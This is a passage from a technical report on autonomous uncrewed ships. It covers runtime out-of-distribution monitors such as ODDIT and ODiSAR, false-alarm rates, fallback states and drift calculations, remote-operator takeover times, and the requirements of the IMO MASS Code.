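However, nobody outside the developer knows the training distribution of such a model. Something every sailor knows may be rare on the internet, as Christensen and colleagues suspect of the diver's flag, and a scene that is new to the ship may be common there. An engineer therefore cannot state in advance the conditions in which the model is reliable, as an ODD requires, and can only test it on examples. Taking a majority vote of three replies offers limited protection. If each reply were independently wrong 30 percent of the time, the majority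 would be wrong about 22 percent of the time. But if the model cannot recognise the flag, all three replies are likely to be wrong.

Restricting the model to pre-checked paths limits the damage it can do. However, the check shows only that a path lies on water, so a path over a diver would pass. The check also relies on a learned network to find the water, and that network, like any other, can fail in glare or spray.

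Both sides are partly right, and the ship can use the model's knowledge without relying on its choice of path. On the example ship, the model could be limited to proposing extra constraints, such as a lower speed or a zone to avoid, while the ordinary planner chose the manoeuvre. If the model missed a hazard, the ship would be no worse off than if it had no model. A false alarm would usually just delay the ship, but it could be dangerous in a narrow channel, so the planner would have to reject any zone that left no safe route and refer it to operators on shore. Because the model can read signs, an opponent could also use a false warning sign to stop the ship.

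## Detecting that the ship has left its trained conditions

When researchers tested Semantic Lookout in a harbour, they raised the alert by hand. A ship with nobody aboard needs a runtime monitor to raise it. This software checks during operation whether inputs, predictions or behaviour are still within expected limits. Because it has no correct answers to compare the predictions with, it can only check for signs that errors have become more likely.

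### What a monitor can compare

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits of the ODD. If the example ship measures waves of 2.7 m, above its limit of 2.5 m, it is outside its ODD. Anyone can inspect this rule, but it covers only conditions that have a stated limit and an instrument to measure them.

Comparing inputs with the training data can also reveal unusual combinations. Suppose the waves in the example ship's training data had a mean height of 1.2 m (standard deviation 0.5 m) and a mean period of 6 seconds (standard deviation 1.5 seconds). Higher waves usually had longer periods, with a correlation ρ of 0.8. The Mahalanobis distance D, a common measure of unfamiliarity, allows for this correlation:

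D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which height and period differ from their means. Waves of 2.2 m with a period of 7.5 seconds give D = 2.2, which is fairly ordinary. Waves of the same height with a period of 4.5 seconds give D = 4.8, and a value this high would occur about once in 100,000 readings if the data followed a bell curve. Both seas are inside the ODD, but the training data contain almost no short, steep seas like the second.

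For camera images, detectors often apply such measures to values inside the image network rather than to the pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, distinguishes detectors built into the model ("filters") from separate ones ("wrappers"). A filter needs less computation than a wrapper, but its performance depends on that of the model it monitors. Either kind can miss an object whose meaning is new but whose texture and shape are familiar, such as the tug and its barge.

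A monitor can also compare the ship's motion with the ship model's prediction. With the rudder at 0.2 rad and no wind, the undamaged example ship should turn at 0.01 rad/s. Damage that halves the rudder effect reduces this to 0.005 rad/s, which is easy to detect. But the damage is hard to detect from small rudder movements, just as K is hard to estimate from them, so it may go unnoticed until the ship has to turn sharply.

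Comparing one sensor with another can expose a fault or a false signal, as in the GNSS checks against radar. The comparison can't expose an error that affects both sensors in the same way, or a case where both correctly show an object but the software misinterprets it.

| Comparison | Degraded inputs | Altered ship response | Unfamiliar meaning | Opponent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with ODD limits | Detects fog; may miss spray on a lens | Misses hidden damage | Misses the tow | Detects jamming; misses a slow false drift |
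| Inputs with training data | Detects strong haze or blur | Misses it if the images look normal | Detects strange shapes; may miss the tow | Misses inputs crafted to look normal |
| Predicted with observed motion | Misses fog | Detects it once the ship manoeuvres | Misses the tow | Misses deceptive traffic |
| One sensor with another | Misses rain that weakens both sensors | Misses it if the sensors agree | Misses the tow if both show two hulls | Misses an attack on both sensors |

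### ODDIT

Researchers at Norway's Simula Research Laboratory and their partners have built two detectors around a digital twin, a software copy of a vessel that runs alongside it on live data. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025) describe the earlier one, ODDIT, in *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*. It works in four steps:

1. A recurrent network, a type of neural network for sequences, reads the last 60 seconds of the vessel's motion and control settings and forecasts its motion for the next 60.
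2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then restores them, reduces each forecast state to eight numbers and rebuilds it. It has learned only from normal motion, so it should rebuild normal states well and unusual ones badly.
3. The software calculates the reconstruction error, the square root of the summed squared differences between the forecast and rebuilt states. The threshold is the mean of these errors in training plus three standard deviations.
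4. If the error exceeds the threshold, ODDIT raises an alarm.

ODDIT does not estimate uncertainty. Its score measures how unusual the forecast looks, without checking it against the motion that follows. ODDIT can therefore warn up to a minute ahead if the last minute's data already contain signs of trouble, but it cannot warn of a gust that has yet to arrive. The forecasting network has learned only normal motion, and if it forecasts normal motion for a damaged ship, ODDIT will not give a warning.

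The threshold does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate either. If the errors in normal operation followed a bell curve, 0.13 percent of them would exceed it, or about two a day at one check a minute. With an arbitrary distribution, up to 10 percent could exceed it, or 144 a day. Isaku and colleagues say they chose the threshold to favour detection over avoiding false alarms, but a lower threshold would serve that aim better.

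The ODDIT tests used five simulated vessels: two cargo ships about 160 and 175 m long, two underwater vehicles and the *Otter*, a small surface craft. Each disturbance lasted two minutes. The table reports two common measures. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD case gets a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50 percent. The true-negative rate at 95 percent detection is the share of normal cases that raise no alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of OOD cases.

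| Cause of the OOD motion | AUROC | True negatives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the measured position | 94.3–99.6% | 83.4–99.3% |
| Rudder angles of 40–50°, against 10–30° in training | 91.9–99.2% | 64.7–97.0% |
| Current of 0.65 m/s, against 0.5 m/s in training | 99.9–100% | 99.7–100% |

In zigzags with a normal rudder angle of 30°, the true-negative rate was 65 percent for one cargo ship and 68 percent for the other. Isaku and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns resembling the disturbance. Ships also turn sharply to avoid collisions, so false alarms could be most frequent during those maneuvers.

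The position-noise results are weak evidence of how well ODDIT would detect spoofing. The listed motion variables do not include position, so ODDIT probably detected the autopilot's reactions to the noise. A false position that drifted smoothly would cause smooth steering, which ODDIT might not detect.

The results for current may partly reflect the test's design. One definition in the paper includes current speed among ODDIT's inputs, but the list of each vessel's controls omits it. If the autoencoder did receive current speed, its input would have contained the disturbance directly. Either way, ODDIT did not do significantly better on current than a baseline that measured the root-mean-square error between the forecast and the true motion.

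ODDIT beat this baseline in most of the other comparisons, but not for one underwater vehicle with extreme rudder angles. Another baseline used Euclidean distance. Its printed formula differs from the root-mean-square error only by a constant factor, so the two baselines should raise identical alarms if their thresholds are set in the same way. Their reported results often differ widely, so the experiments must have applied them differently from the description. This makes ODDIT's advantage over them hard to interpret.

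### ODiSAR

Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025) present the later detector, ODiSAR, in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*. A transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, forecasts the ship's forward and sideways speed, turn rate, roll angle and roll rate. It then reconstructs the forecast, and a large difference between the forecast and its reconstruction suggests unfamiliar motion.

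ODiSAR also estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts with Monte Carlo dropout. It repeats each forecast several times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and calculates the variance of the results. If four runs forecast turn rates of 0.010, 0.012, 0.009 and 0.013 rad/s (invented numbers), their standard deviation is 0.0016 rad/s. If they forecast 0.002, 0.020, 0.011 and 0.011 rad/s, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is four times as large.

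Reconstruction error and variance each have a threshold, set at its mean plus k standard deviations on normal validation data (for example, k = 3). The reconstruction error alone determines whether a forecast is classified as out-of-distribution (OOD), while the variance determines whether that classification is labelled confident or uncertain. An alarm lists the three motion variables with the largest reconstruction errors, which can help an engineer or the ship's software find the cause.

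Isaku and colleagues suggest that confident alarms could trigger an immediate response, while uncertain ones could go to a human for review. But in the ship tests, 33 to 39 percent of all forecasts were classed as OOD and uncertain, and under 5 percent as OOD and confident. Nearly every alarm would therefore go to a person, who may be unreachable if the shore link has failed. In a second case study, with an indoor robot, all the alarms were confident even though detection was less accurate. Isaku and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone is not enough to detect OOD cases. The York review is stricter and considers Monte Carlo dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation.

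ODiSAR's best figures, an AUROC of 98 percent and a true-negative rate of 96 percent at 95 percent detection, come from the ship case study. The study simulated a ro-ro ferry in K-Sim Navigation, Kongsberg Maritime's bridge simulator. The ferry made zigzags, turns and random manoeuvres in 20-minute runs. The researchers added wind, waves and current between minutes 7 and 14 and labelled this period out-of-distribution (OOD). Runs began with no disturbance in cases 1 and 3, and with light wind and waves in case 2.

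| Test | AUROC | True negatives at 95% detection | Same, with forecast error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry, case 1 | 97.9% | 95.6% | 64.2% |
| Ferry, case 2 | 98.6% | 96.7% | 92.2% |
| Ferry, case 3 | 97.4% | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Ferry, all data | 97.5% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Indoor robot | 96.5% | 94.4% | 88.0% |

Case 2 gave the highest true-negative rate. Over all the ferry data, ODiSAR would raise false alarms in 4.9 percent of normal cases, a useful but modest improvement on the baseline's 7.3 percent. Isaku and colleagues emphasise a much larger gap in the F1-score, which combines precision and recall: 94 percent for ODiSAR and 64 percent for the baseline. Because the baseline's AUROC was only about two points lower, most of that gap probably comes from a badly placed threshold, which better tuning could correct.

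Training ODiSAR only on random manoeuvres lowered its true-negative rate over all the ferry data to 92.9 percent. That is still encouraging, because the tests included zigzags and turns absent from training. But the out-of-distribution cases were all strong wind, waves and current in a simulator, with no ice, damage or gradual loss of thrust.

The true-negative rates also depend on a threshold chosen to catch 95 percent of OOD cases. Choosing it required labelled OOD data, which a ship at sea would not have. ODiSAR would instead use the threshold set from normal data, and its detection rate for a new kind of disturbance would be unknown.

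### How many alarms would be real

Even if those rates held at sea, most alarms would be false, because OOD conditions are rare. Suppose that one minute in 1,000 is OOD and the example ship checks once a minute. Of the 1,440 checks a day, about 1.4 fall in OOD minutes, and the detector catches 95 percent of those. The other 1,438.6 checks produce false alarms 4 percent of the time, or about 58 a day. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

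d·p/(d·p + f·(1 − p)),

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of OOD time. With d = 0.95, f = 0.04 and p = 0.001, the result is about 2 percent.

In ODiSAR's ferry tests, 7 of every 20 minutes were OOD. At that rate (p = 0.35), 93 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real. A monitor could therefore produce these test results and still be nearly useless on a quiet voyage. The example ship would slow down or call the shore about every 25 minutes if it did so at every alarm. For half the alarms on that ship to be real, the detector would need a true-negative rate of 99.9 percent.

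### Combining successive checks

The ship can wait for several alarms before it acts. The table shows the effect of waiting, assuming that errors in successive checks are independent and the OOD condition lasts through all of them.

| Rule | False alarms per day | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any single alarm | 58 | 95% |
| Two alarms in three checks | 6.7 | 99.3% |
| Three alarms in a row | 0.09 | 85.7% |

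Waiting for two more checks takes two minutes, during which the example ship travels 720 m. This delay may be acceptable in open water but not in a channel.

Combining anomaly scores can preserve information that yes-or-no alarms discard. The York review cites a method that does this for time series using Fisher's test. Suppose three successive scores are each so high that only 6 percent of normal scores would reach them. None would raise an alarm at a 4 percent threshold. But if the scores are independent, the probability of such a combined result in normal conditions is about 1 percent under Fisher's test, low enough to raise an alarm.

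Successive errors at sea are rarely independent. If ODDIT checked every second, two successive checks would share 59 of their 60 seconds of input. Checking once a minute avoids this overlap, but the same sea conditions still affect successive checks. Suppose a harmless swell from an unusual direction is present 5 percent of the time and causes false alarms in 70 percent of checks. At other times the false alarm rate is about 0.5 percent, so the average is still 4 percent. Three false alarms in a row would then occur about 25 times a day, rather than the 0.09 times expected if errors were independent. These would cluster during the swell, so the ship could treat each cluster as one event, but it would still be in a state of alarm for much of the swell.

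Missed detections can be correlated too. If a detector always catches 95 percent of the possible disturbances and never catches the rest, repeating the check leaves the detection rate at 95 percent. Adding a monitor that uses different data may help more. For example, a camera-based detector may miss rudder damage however often it checks, but comparing the ship's predicted and observed motion can reveal the damage in the next sharp turn.

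### What a detector cannot learn

Detectors such as ODDIT learn from normal data because nobody can collect examples of every possible OOD condition. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and its extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), that no method can succeed for every combination of normal and OOD data, so success requires assumptions about what the OOD data may look like.

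*GradPCA* (2025) includes a simple version of the limit: for any detector and any training distribution, some OOD distribution makes the detector no better than random guessing. Suppose every OOD input is of a kind that the detector accepts as normal. If half of all inputs are OOD, the detector is then right at most half the time, no better than a coin toss. Collecting more training data from normal conditions cannot rule this out, because those data contain no information about the OOD inputs.

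Requiring that normal and OOD inputs never coincide is not enough to solve the problem. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, even for methods that may use as much training data as each case needs. Their result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The problem remains difficult because any finite set of examples leaves gaps. Suppose the training data contain wave periods of 5.9 and 6.1 seconds but none of 6.0. An engineer would call 6.0 normal, but only by assuming that values close to normal ones are also normal.

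Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection is possible if OOD inputs always lie more than some distance τ from normal ones. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the normal region. Detection is also possible if normal and OOD inputs do not overlap and the probability density of either changes smoothly.

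The detector can still need an impractical amount of data, because combinations of measurements multiply as combinations of conditions do across the ODD. With six measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1, and a τ of 0.1 applied to the measurement that differs most, it may need examples in up to a million cells 0.1 wide.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work well because real data and the usual test sets have these helpful properties. That is plausible for the ship in thick fog, whose images differ greatly from clear ones, but much less so for the tug and barge, which look almost like ordinary traffic. An opponent also has a reason to violate the assumption by choosing inputs as close as possible to normal ones.

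ODDIT also relies on assumptions about OOD data. Isaku and colleagues trained its networks only on normal motion but chose the autoencoder's layout by its AUROC, which requires OOD examples, so the layout may favour disturbances like those examples. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting a universal detector and recommend different algorithms for different situations. A detection rate for a ship is therefore meaningful only with a list of the changes it applies to.

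### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

Even a perfect OOD detector would not detect danger perfectly. ODDIT's highest scores were for a current 0.15 m/s stronger than in training. The example ship could easily correct for such a current in open water, so an alarm there would be accurate but of little use. The York review criticises studies that treat OOD as unsafe and in-distribution as safe, but adds that a safety argument based on the intended operating conditions cannot guarantee safety outside them, even if the ship copes well.

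Familiar conditions can also be dangerous. Suppose a strong wind forces the undamaged example ship to hold 0.6 rad of rudder, just short of the 0.61 limit. If the training data include many such winds, the forecast will be accurate and an OOD detector will not raise an alarm, although the ship has almost no rudder left for a gust. Checking the remaining rudder angle directly would reveal the danger at once.

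A model can also be wrong about inputs like those it learned from. In an example from the York review, a car's network fails to learn a traffic sign that appears in its training images, because its developers chose the settings that gave the best overall score. Comparing that sign with the training data would not show anything unusual. Finding such errors requires testing the model's accuracy or training a separate detector to predict its mistakes.

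### Where detectors enter a safety argument

The York review places OOD detectors at several points in a safety argument, starting with the specification. Developers should state a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. For the example ship, a requirement expressed in events and time would be more useful, such as one false alarm a week. At one check a minute, that means a true-negative rate of 99.99 percent, far above ODiSAR's results. The requirement should also state how soon the monitor must detect each change, because a correct alarm can come too late for the ship to respond.

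During data collection, detectors can help find gaps in the training data and examples that do not belong there. If the example ship's data contain few short, steep seas, the developers can collect more data in those conditions or narrow the ODD. During training and independent testing, detectors can help show where the model is unreliable, and their results can count towards the decision to release it. These uses are less demanding than monitoring at sea because an engineer has time to investigate each alarm and discard the false ones.

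In operation, the monitor provides evidence that the conditions assumed in the safety argument still hold. It has to check for sudden changes, such as a failed light, and for slow ones, such as gradual sensor wear, which may show up only in data from many days. According to the York review, most research examines how OOD data affect the learned model rather than how the resulting errors spread through the system. The ship's developers therefore have to trace each missed detection to its consequence, for example from an undetected tow to a course that crosses the towline.

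The monitor's performance also needs checking. If the example ship's specification allows one false alarm a week and the ship's log shows ten, the evidence for the monitor no longer matches how it performs. The developers then have to revise the monitor or the safety argument, even if the ship was never in danger.

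## Planning what the ship does when it cannot adapt

A monitor's alarm helps only if the ship has a safe response to it. The response may be an adaptation, such as correcting the ship model or relying more on radar. If no adaptation works, or it is unclear whether one has worked, the ship needs a fallback that its designers chose and tested before departure. A driverless car can often pull over and stop, but a ship has no roadside, and wind and current keep moving it after its engines stop.

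### The choices and their hazards

| Fallback | What it needs | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Enough speed left to steer | The rudder loses force |
| Continue on a simpler controller | Working steering gear and compass; a usable view of traffic | The ship goes further into the conditions that caused the alarm |
| Hold position | Thrusters stronger than wind and current; a reliable position | The ship follows a false position or blocks traffic |
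| Head into the waves | Propulsion, steering and open water ahead | The bow slams into waves; fuel runs down |
| Anchor | Shallow water, a firm seabed and room to swing | The anchor drags or damages a cable |
| Retreat to known water | Propulsion, steering, position and an approved route | The storm or the opponent follows |
| Hand over to shore | A secure link, a free operator and time | The operator acts too late or misunderstands the situation |

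Slowing down gains the ship little time in strong wind, because it needs speed to hold its course. In the steering example, the ship needs a rudder angle of 0.4(6/u)² rad at a speed of u m/s. Below about 4.9 m/s, this angle exceeds the rudder's limit and the ship can no longer hold its course. Slowing from 6 m/s to that speed lengthens the time before the ship meets an oncoming vessel, first seen at 2 nautical miles, from 309 to 340 seconds.

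Switching to a simpler controller helps if the adaptive part of the software is at fault, for instance after adapting to a broken gyroscope. The ship must also discard the adapted values, or the error will carry over to the simpler controller. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), designers should define the fallback response in advance and be able to test it. This favours a fixed controller, because nobody can test in advance what a controller will learn during an emergency.

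A ship must know where it is to hold its position. If a spoofer shifts its GNSS position, the thrusters correct for the false movement and push the ship in the opposite direction. Without GNSS, the ship can use its speed log to stay still relative to the water, but it still drifts with the current. Near land, it can use radar to keep a fixed distance from a buoy or a stretch of shore.

Retreat works well against hazards that stay in one place, such as jamming around a base, but less well against weather, because a storm moving at 20 knots overtakes a ship retreating at 12.

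An engine failure removes five of the seven fallbacks at once, leaving only the anchor and the operator ashore, who cannot steer a ship that has no propulsion. The IMO code recommends that more than one independent fallback state be available at any time during normal operation if the risk assessment calls for it. Holding position and retreating would not count as independent if both use the same engines and GNSS receiver.

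### How far a stopped ship drifts

A ship without propulsion drifts at the speed at which the water's resistance balances the push of the wind. If the drag coefficients in air and water are equal, that speed is

v = W·√(ρₐAₐ/(ρ_wA_w)),

where W is the wind speed, ρₐ and ρ_w are the densities of air and water (about 1.2 and 1,025 kg/m³), and Aₐ and A_w are the areas of the ship's side above and below the waterline. Suppose the example ship has twice as much side above the water as below. It then drifts at about 4.8 percent of the wind speed, so a 16 m/s wind moves it at 0.77 m/s, or 1.5 knots. Waves and current come on top of this.

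If a tug needs four hours to arrive, the ship drifts 6 nautical miles in the meantime. With a shoal 7 nautical miles downwind, it seems to have a mile to spare. But an unknown current of up to 0.5 knots can add 2 nautical miles, and the ship could then run aground after three and a half hours. A safer estimate of the time available is

t = (D − x − m)/(v + c),

where D is the distance to the shoal, x the present position error, m a safety margin and c the unknown current. With x and m both at 0.5 nautical miles, t is (7 − 1)/2 = 3 hours, an hour less than the tug needs. In a 24 m/s wind, the same formula gives about 2.2 hours, and the tug may take longer because of the weather.

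The anchor can stop the drift if the ship reaches anchoring depth long enough before it reaches the shoal. Suppose the ship can anchor in depths up to 40 m, and the seabed rises to that depth 2 nautical miles from the shoal. Drifting at 2 knots, the ship has one hour to anchor. An echo sounder can show when the depth is right even if the ship has lost its position fix, but not whether a power cable lies below. With 150 m of chain out in 30 m of water, the 60-metre ship also swings through a circle about 207 m in radius, which must be free of rocks and other ships.

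### Other dangers of stopping

Many ships turn side-on to the waves when they lose propulsion. The waves then roll the ship at their own period, and the rolling builds up if that period is close to the ship's natural roll period. The earlier formula gives a natural period of about 10 seconds for the example ship (GM = 0.8 m, k = 4.5 m), so waves with a 10-second period are close to the worst case when it lies across them.

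If the ship has propulsion, it can avoid both problems by turning its bow to the waves. Ten-second waves are about 156 m long and travel at 15.6 m/s. If the ship heads into them at 3 m/s, it meets one every 8.4 seconds, and they mostly pitch it instead of rolling it. It has to go fast enough to steer, but not so fast that the bow slams. IMO recommends a stability system that can suggest speed and course changes to suit the wave direction. On an uncrewed ship without a shore link, nobody receives the suggestion, so the fallback software has to act on it.

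A stopped ship also obstructs other traffic. Under the COLREGs, a power-driven ship that stops by choice is still under way and has to give way when the rules require it. A ship may signal that it is "not under command", which obliges most other vessels to keep clear, only if exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring. If another ship passes every ten minutes, 24 crews have to avoid the example ship during a four-hour drift. Jamming makes the drifting ship harder to avoid, because it may broadcast no AIS position or a wrong one.

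Finally, a stopped ship is easier to seize. According to the US Navy, Iranian naval vessels seized three of its Saildrones, 7-metre uncrewed sailing craft that carry sensors, in August and September 2022. One Iranian vessel towed a craft in the Persian Gulf, and another took two aboard in the Red Sea. The Iranians released all three after American forces intervened. A 60-metre ship is much harder to carry off, but boarders could still take its cargo or computers.

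Stopping is more dangerous when an opponent can trigger it. If the example ship always stops when it loses its shore link, anyone with a strong enough jammer can halt it wherever they like. In contested waters, the ship's usual response to a lost link should therefore be to continue along a route its master has already approved.

### How quickly a person can take over

When a ship hands control to shore, an operator can apply human judgement, but only after understanding the situation. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, studied this in a simulator with 32 participants, some navigators and some gamers. Participants first responded to a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to them. They then had to notice a second event and take control without being asked.

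The experiment randomly varied whether participants watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised one or three vessels, had 20 or 60 seconds to act, and had software to support their decisions. They did worse with three vessels, with only 20 seconds to act, and without the software. The longer watch bored them but had only minor effects on performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

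Five factors at two settings each give 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants. The experiment can therefore compare about 16 people with 16 others on each factor, but it is weak evidence about combinations, such as three vessels and 20 seconds together. Participants also watched for only half an hour, which is short compared with a shift at a remote operations centre. The second task matters most for the example ship, because it resembles a case in which the ship's monitor has missed the problem and no alarm sounds. That task always came second, so practice may have made it easier.

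According to Christensen and colleagues, an experiment on highly automated inland vessels (Shyshova et al., 2024) showed that takeovers can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Real scenes are more complicated, so 20 seconds is better treated as a minimum than as a typical value.

Experienced captains give much longer times. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners online about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, when they must take over a ship that others have been running. On average, the captains said they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest answers were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

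Some captains also recalled particular calls:

| Call | Time to arrive and understand | Time available before it was too late |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 min | 10.3 min |
| Most stressful | 3.1 min | 8.1 min |

These averages are from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already sitting at a console would not need to make. But the operator of an uncrewed ship has no junior officer to give a handover, and depends entirely on alarms, displays and sensor data. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the junior officer's handover as effective, and only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages.

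The three studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the ship's plan should allow for a wait of between 20 seconds and several minutes before an operator takes over. If an oncoming vessel appears at the example ship's visibility limit, 309 seconds before they would meet, a 20-second takeover leaves the operator 289 seconds to avoid a collision, and a 2.9-minute takeover leaves 135 seconds. A 10-minute takeover would end almost five minutes after the vessels met.

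The ship therefore cannot rely on a handover to prevent a collision that is already developing. It has to avoid the other vessel itself and leave slower decisions, such as where to shelter, to the operator. Designers should also plan for slow takeovers rather than the average one. If jamming affects three ships under one operator and each takeover takes three minutes, the operator starts on the third ship after six minutes and has control of it after nine.

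### What the code requires

Christensen and colleagues designed Semantic Lookout around the 2024 draft of the IMO code, which included duties to detect a departure from the ODD, enter a fallback state, and notify the crew and operator. IMO kept these duties in the adopted text, which is not yet mandatory.

Under the adopted text, a ship should also raise an alert when a critical system is about to leave its ODD, when the ship needs a fallback state and when it cannot enter one. A fallback state should prevent the situation from getting worse and should not itself create an intolerable risk. If the ship cannot stay within the predefined fallback state, contingency plans apply. For the example ship, drifting in open water could be a fallback state, and calling for rescue as it nears a shoal could be a contingency plan.

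These duties depend on designers foreseeing the reasons for a fallback. The survey by Wróbel and colleagues suggests that this is difficult even for experts. None of the captains mentioned fire when asked why officers had called them to the bridge, and some named it only when later asked about their most stressful call. The ship should therefore also have a general fallback for alarms that match none of the expected causes.

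IMO's draft, as Christensen and colleagues quote it, required that people be able to override the navigation system "at all times". The adopted version omits those words and recommends that people be able to override the system from any location where they can control navigation. The means of override should be simple, independent of that system, and allow them to take control immediately.

"Immediately" applies to the equipment. A joystick can give an operator control within a second, but the operator may need minutes to know what to do with it. IMO separately recommends that operators get "ample time" and enough information before they assume responsibility. The code doesn't specify "ample time" in seconds, so designers have to derive a figure from takeover trials with their own displays and operators.

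### When jamming cuts the shore link

With nobody aboard and no link, an operator can't override anything. The adopted wording on override avoids a direct contradiction, because a centre that has lost its link is no longer a place from which anyone can control navigation. But the code still says that remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over, and that a human master should have the means to intervene. Working from an advanced draft, Friedman (2026) argues more broadly in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the duty of human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. She also doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

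Under the code, a ship that loses communication after a security incident should enter an appropriate fallback state and be able to stay there until it regains secure communication and control. For other losses of connection, the code recommends a fallback state only "when necessary". The example ship should follow the stricter rule until it has identified the cause of the lost connection.

A ship may have to stay in a fallback state for a long time before its link returns. Interference around Hormuz has lasted for months, and a ship that heads into the waves uses fuel every hour. Each fallback therefore needs a time limit and a next step. The next step may be a retreat, but under the code, the navigation system should not be able to change the voyage plan without the master's approval, which a ship cannot request after losing its link. The simplest solution is for the master to approve the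 retreat routes and the conditions for using them before departure, so that any retreat is already part of the voyage plan.

If an intruder controls the shore centre, a working link can be more dangerous than a lost one. IMO recommends a separate mechanism to cut off communication and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state unless people can safely take control from another location. It should reconnect to the centre only after someone has confirmed that the centre is secure. If the ship accepted any valid-looking command after a period of silence, the intruder could easily take control of it.

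### Choosing among the fallbacks

IMO's form for recording an approved ship lists the entry conditions and response for each fallback state, and any order in which the ship should try them. The table below gives these details for the example ship. The drift time, t in the formula above, is "long" if it exceeds the time that help needs to arrive. Drift time matters even while the engines work, because they may fail later. A position is reliable if GNSS agrees with recent radar fixes, or if the estimated error without GNSS is under half a nautical mile.

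Suppose jamming blocks both GNSS and the shore link when the ship is 7 nautical miles upwind of the shoal and has had no recent radar fix. Its drift time is at most three hours, which is short because a tug needs four. The ship should anchor, but if the water is 80 m deep, which is too deep to anchor, it has to move slowly towards deeper water. If it stopped and waited, an engine failure could put it on the shoal before the tug arrived.

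While the ship can steer, avoiding nearby vessels takes priority over every row, and the ship steers with the fixed controller throughout. It should wait until conditions have been stable for perhaps ten minutes before it leaves a fallback. Otherwise an opponent who switches a jammer on and off could make it turn back and forth in traffic.

| Propulsion and steering | Position | Shore link | Drift time | First choice | If that fails or takes too long |
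|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Reliable | Working | Long or short | Slow down within steering limits and hand over to shore | Hold position in calm water with little traffic; otherwise retreat |
| Working | Reliable | Lost | Long or short | Retreat on a route approved before departure | Head into the waves if the drift time is long; anchor if it is short |
| Working | Uncertain | Working | Long | Head slowly into the waves and hand over to shore | Steer by compass towards open water |
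| Working | Uncertain | Lost | Long | Steer by compass towards open water, out of the jammed area if possible | Head slowly into the waves |
| Working | Uncertain | Working or lost | Short | Anchor, if depth and seabed allow | Move slowly towards deeper water by radar and echo sounder |
| Weak | Any | Working or lost | Long | Head into the waves and call a tug by any working radio | Drift, show "not under command" signals and prepare the anchor |
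| None | Any | Working or lost | Long | Drift, show "not under command" signals and call a tug | Anchor as soon as the water is shallow enough |
| Weak or none | Any | Working or lost | Short | Anchor as soon as depth allows and warn nearby ships | Use any remaining thrust to slow the drift and send a distress call |

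## Finding out what tests can show

Developers can test a row of the example ship's fallback table directly, for instance by cutting the shore link and seeing whether the ship retreats along its approved route. It is much harder to learn how the ship will behave in conditions that nobody anticipated when writing the table.

### Why unfamiliar conditions are hard to test

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which checks a system in a chosen set of conditions, from verification, which proves that it meets a requirement in every possible condition. A proof needs a description of those conditions, but no complete list of OOD conditions exists. The example ship's table includes the tug and its tow only because an engineer thought of them.

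Situations missing from the tests matter even if each one is rare, because together they can be common. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the classification society DNV, describes a long tail of situations, from those that arise within months to those that arise once in a century. If 10,000 kinds of situation each arise once in 10,000 ship-years (invented numbers), a ship meets one of them every year on average. How often a situation arises can also change between the trials and the voyage, as it did with jamming around Hormuz in 2026.

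In many encounters, it is unclear what counts as a pass. The COLREGs require a "safe speed" and "good seamanship", and Vasanthan and colleagues point out that the rules are deliberately flexible so that they fit many situations. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 rules lack measurable quantities for judging compliance. A tester can set a threshold, such as a turn of at least 30 degrees for an action that must be "readily apparent". But a turn of 29 degrees would then fail, even though another crew could hardly tell it from a turn of 31 degrees.

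Compliance with the COLREGs still matters. Breaches of them were the largest contributing factor in an analysis of 513 collisions cited in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), so tests also have to include other vessels that break the rules.

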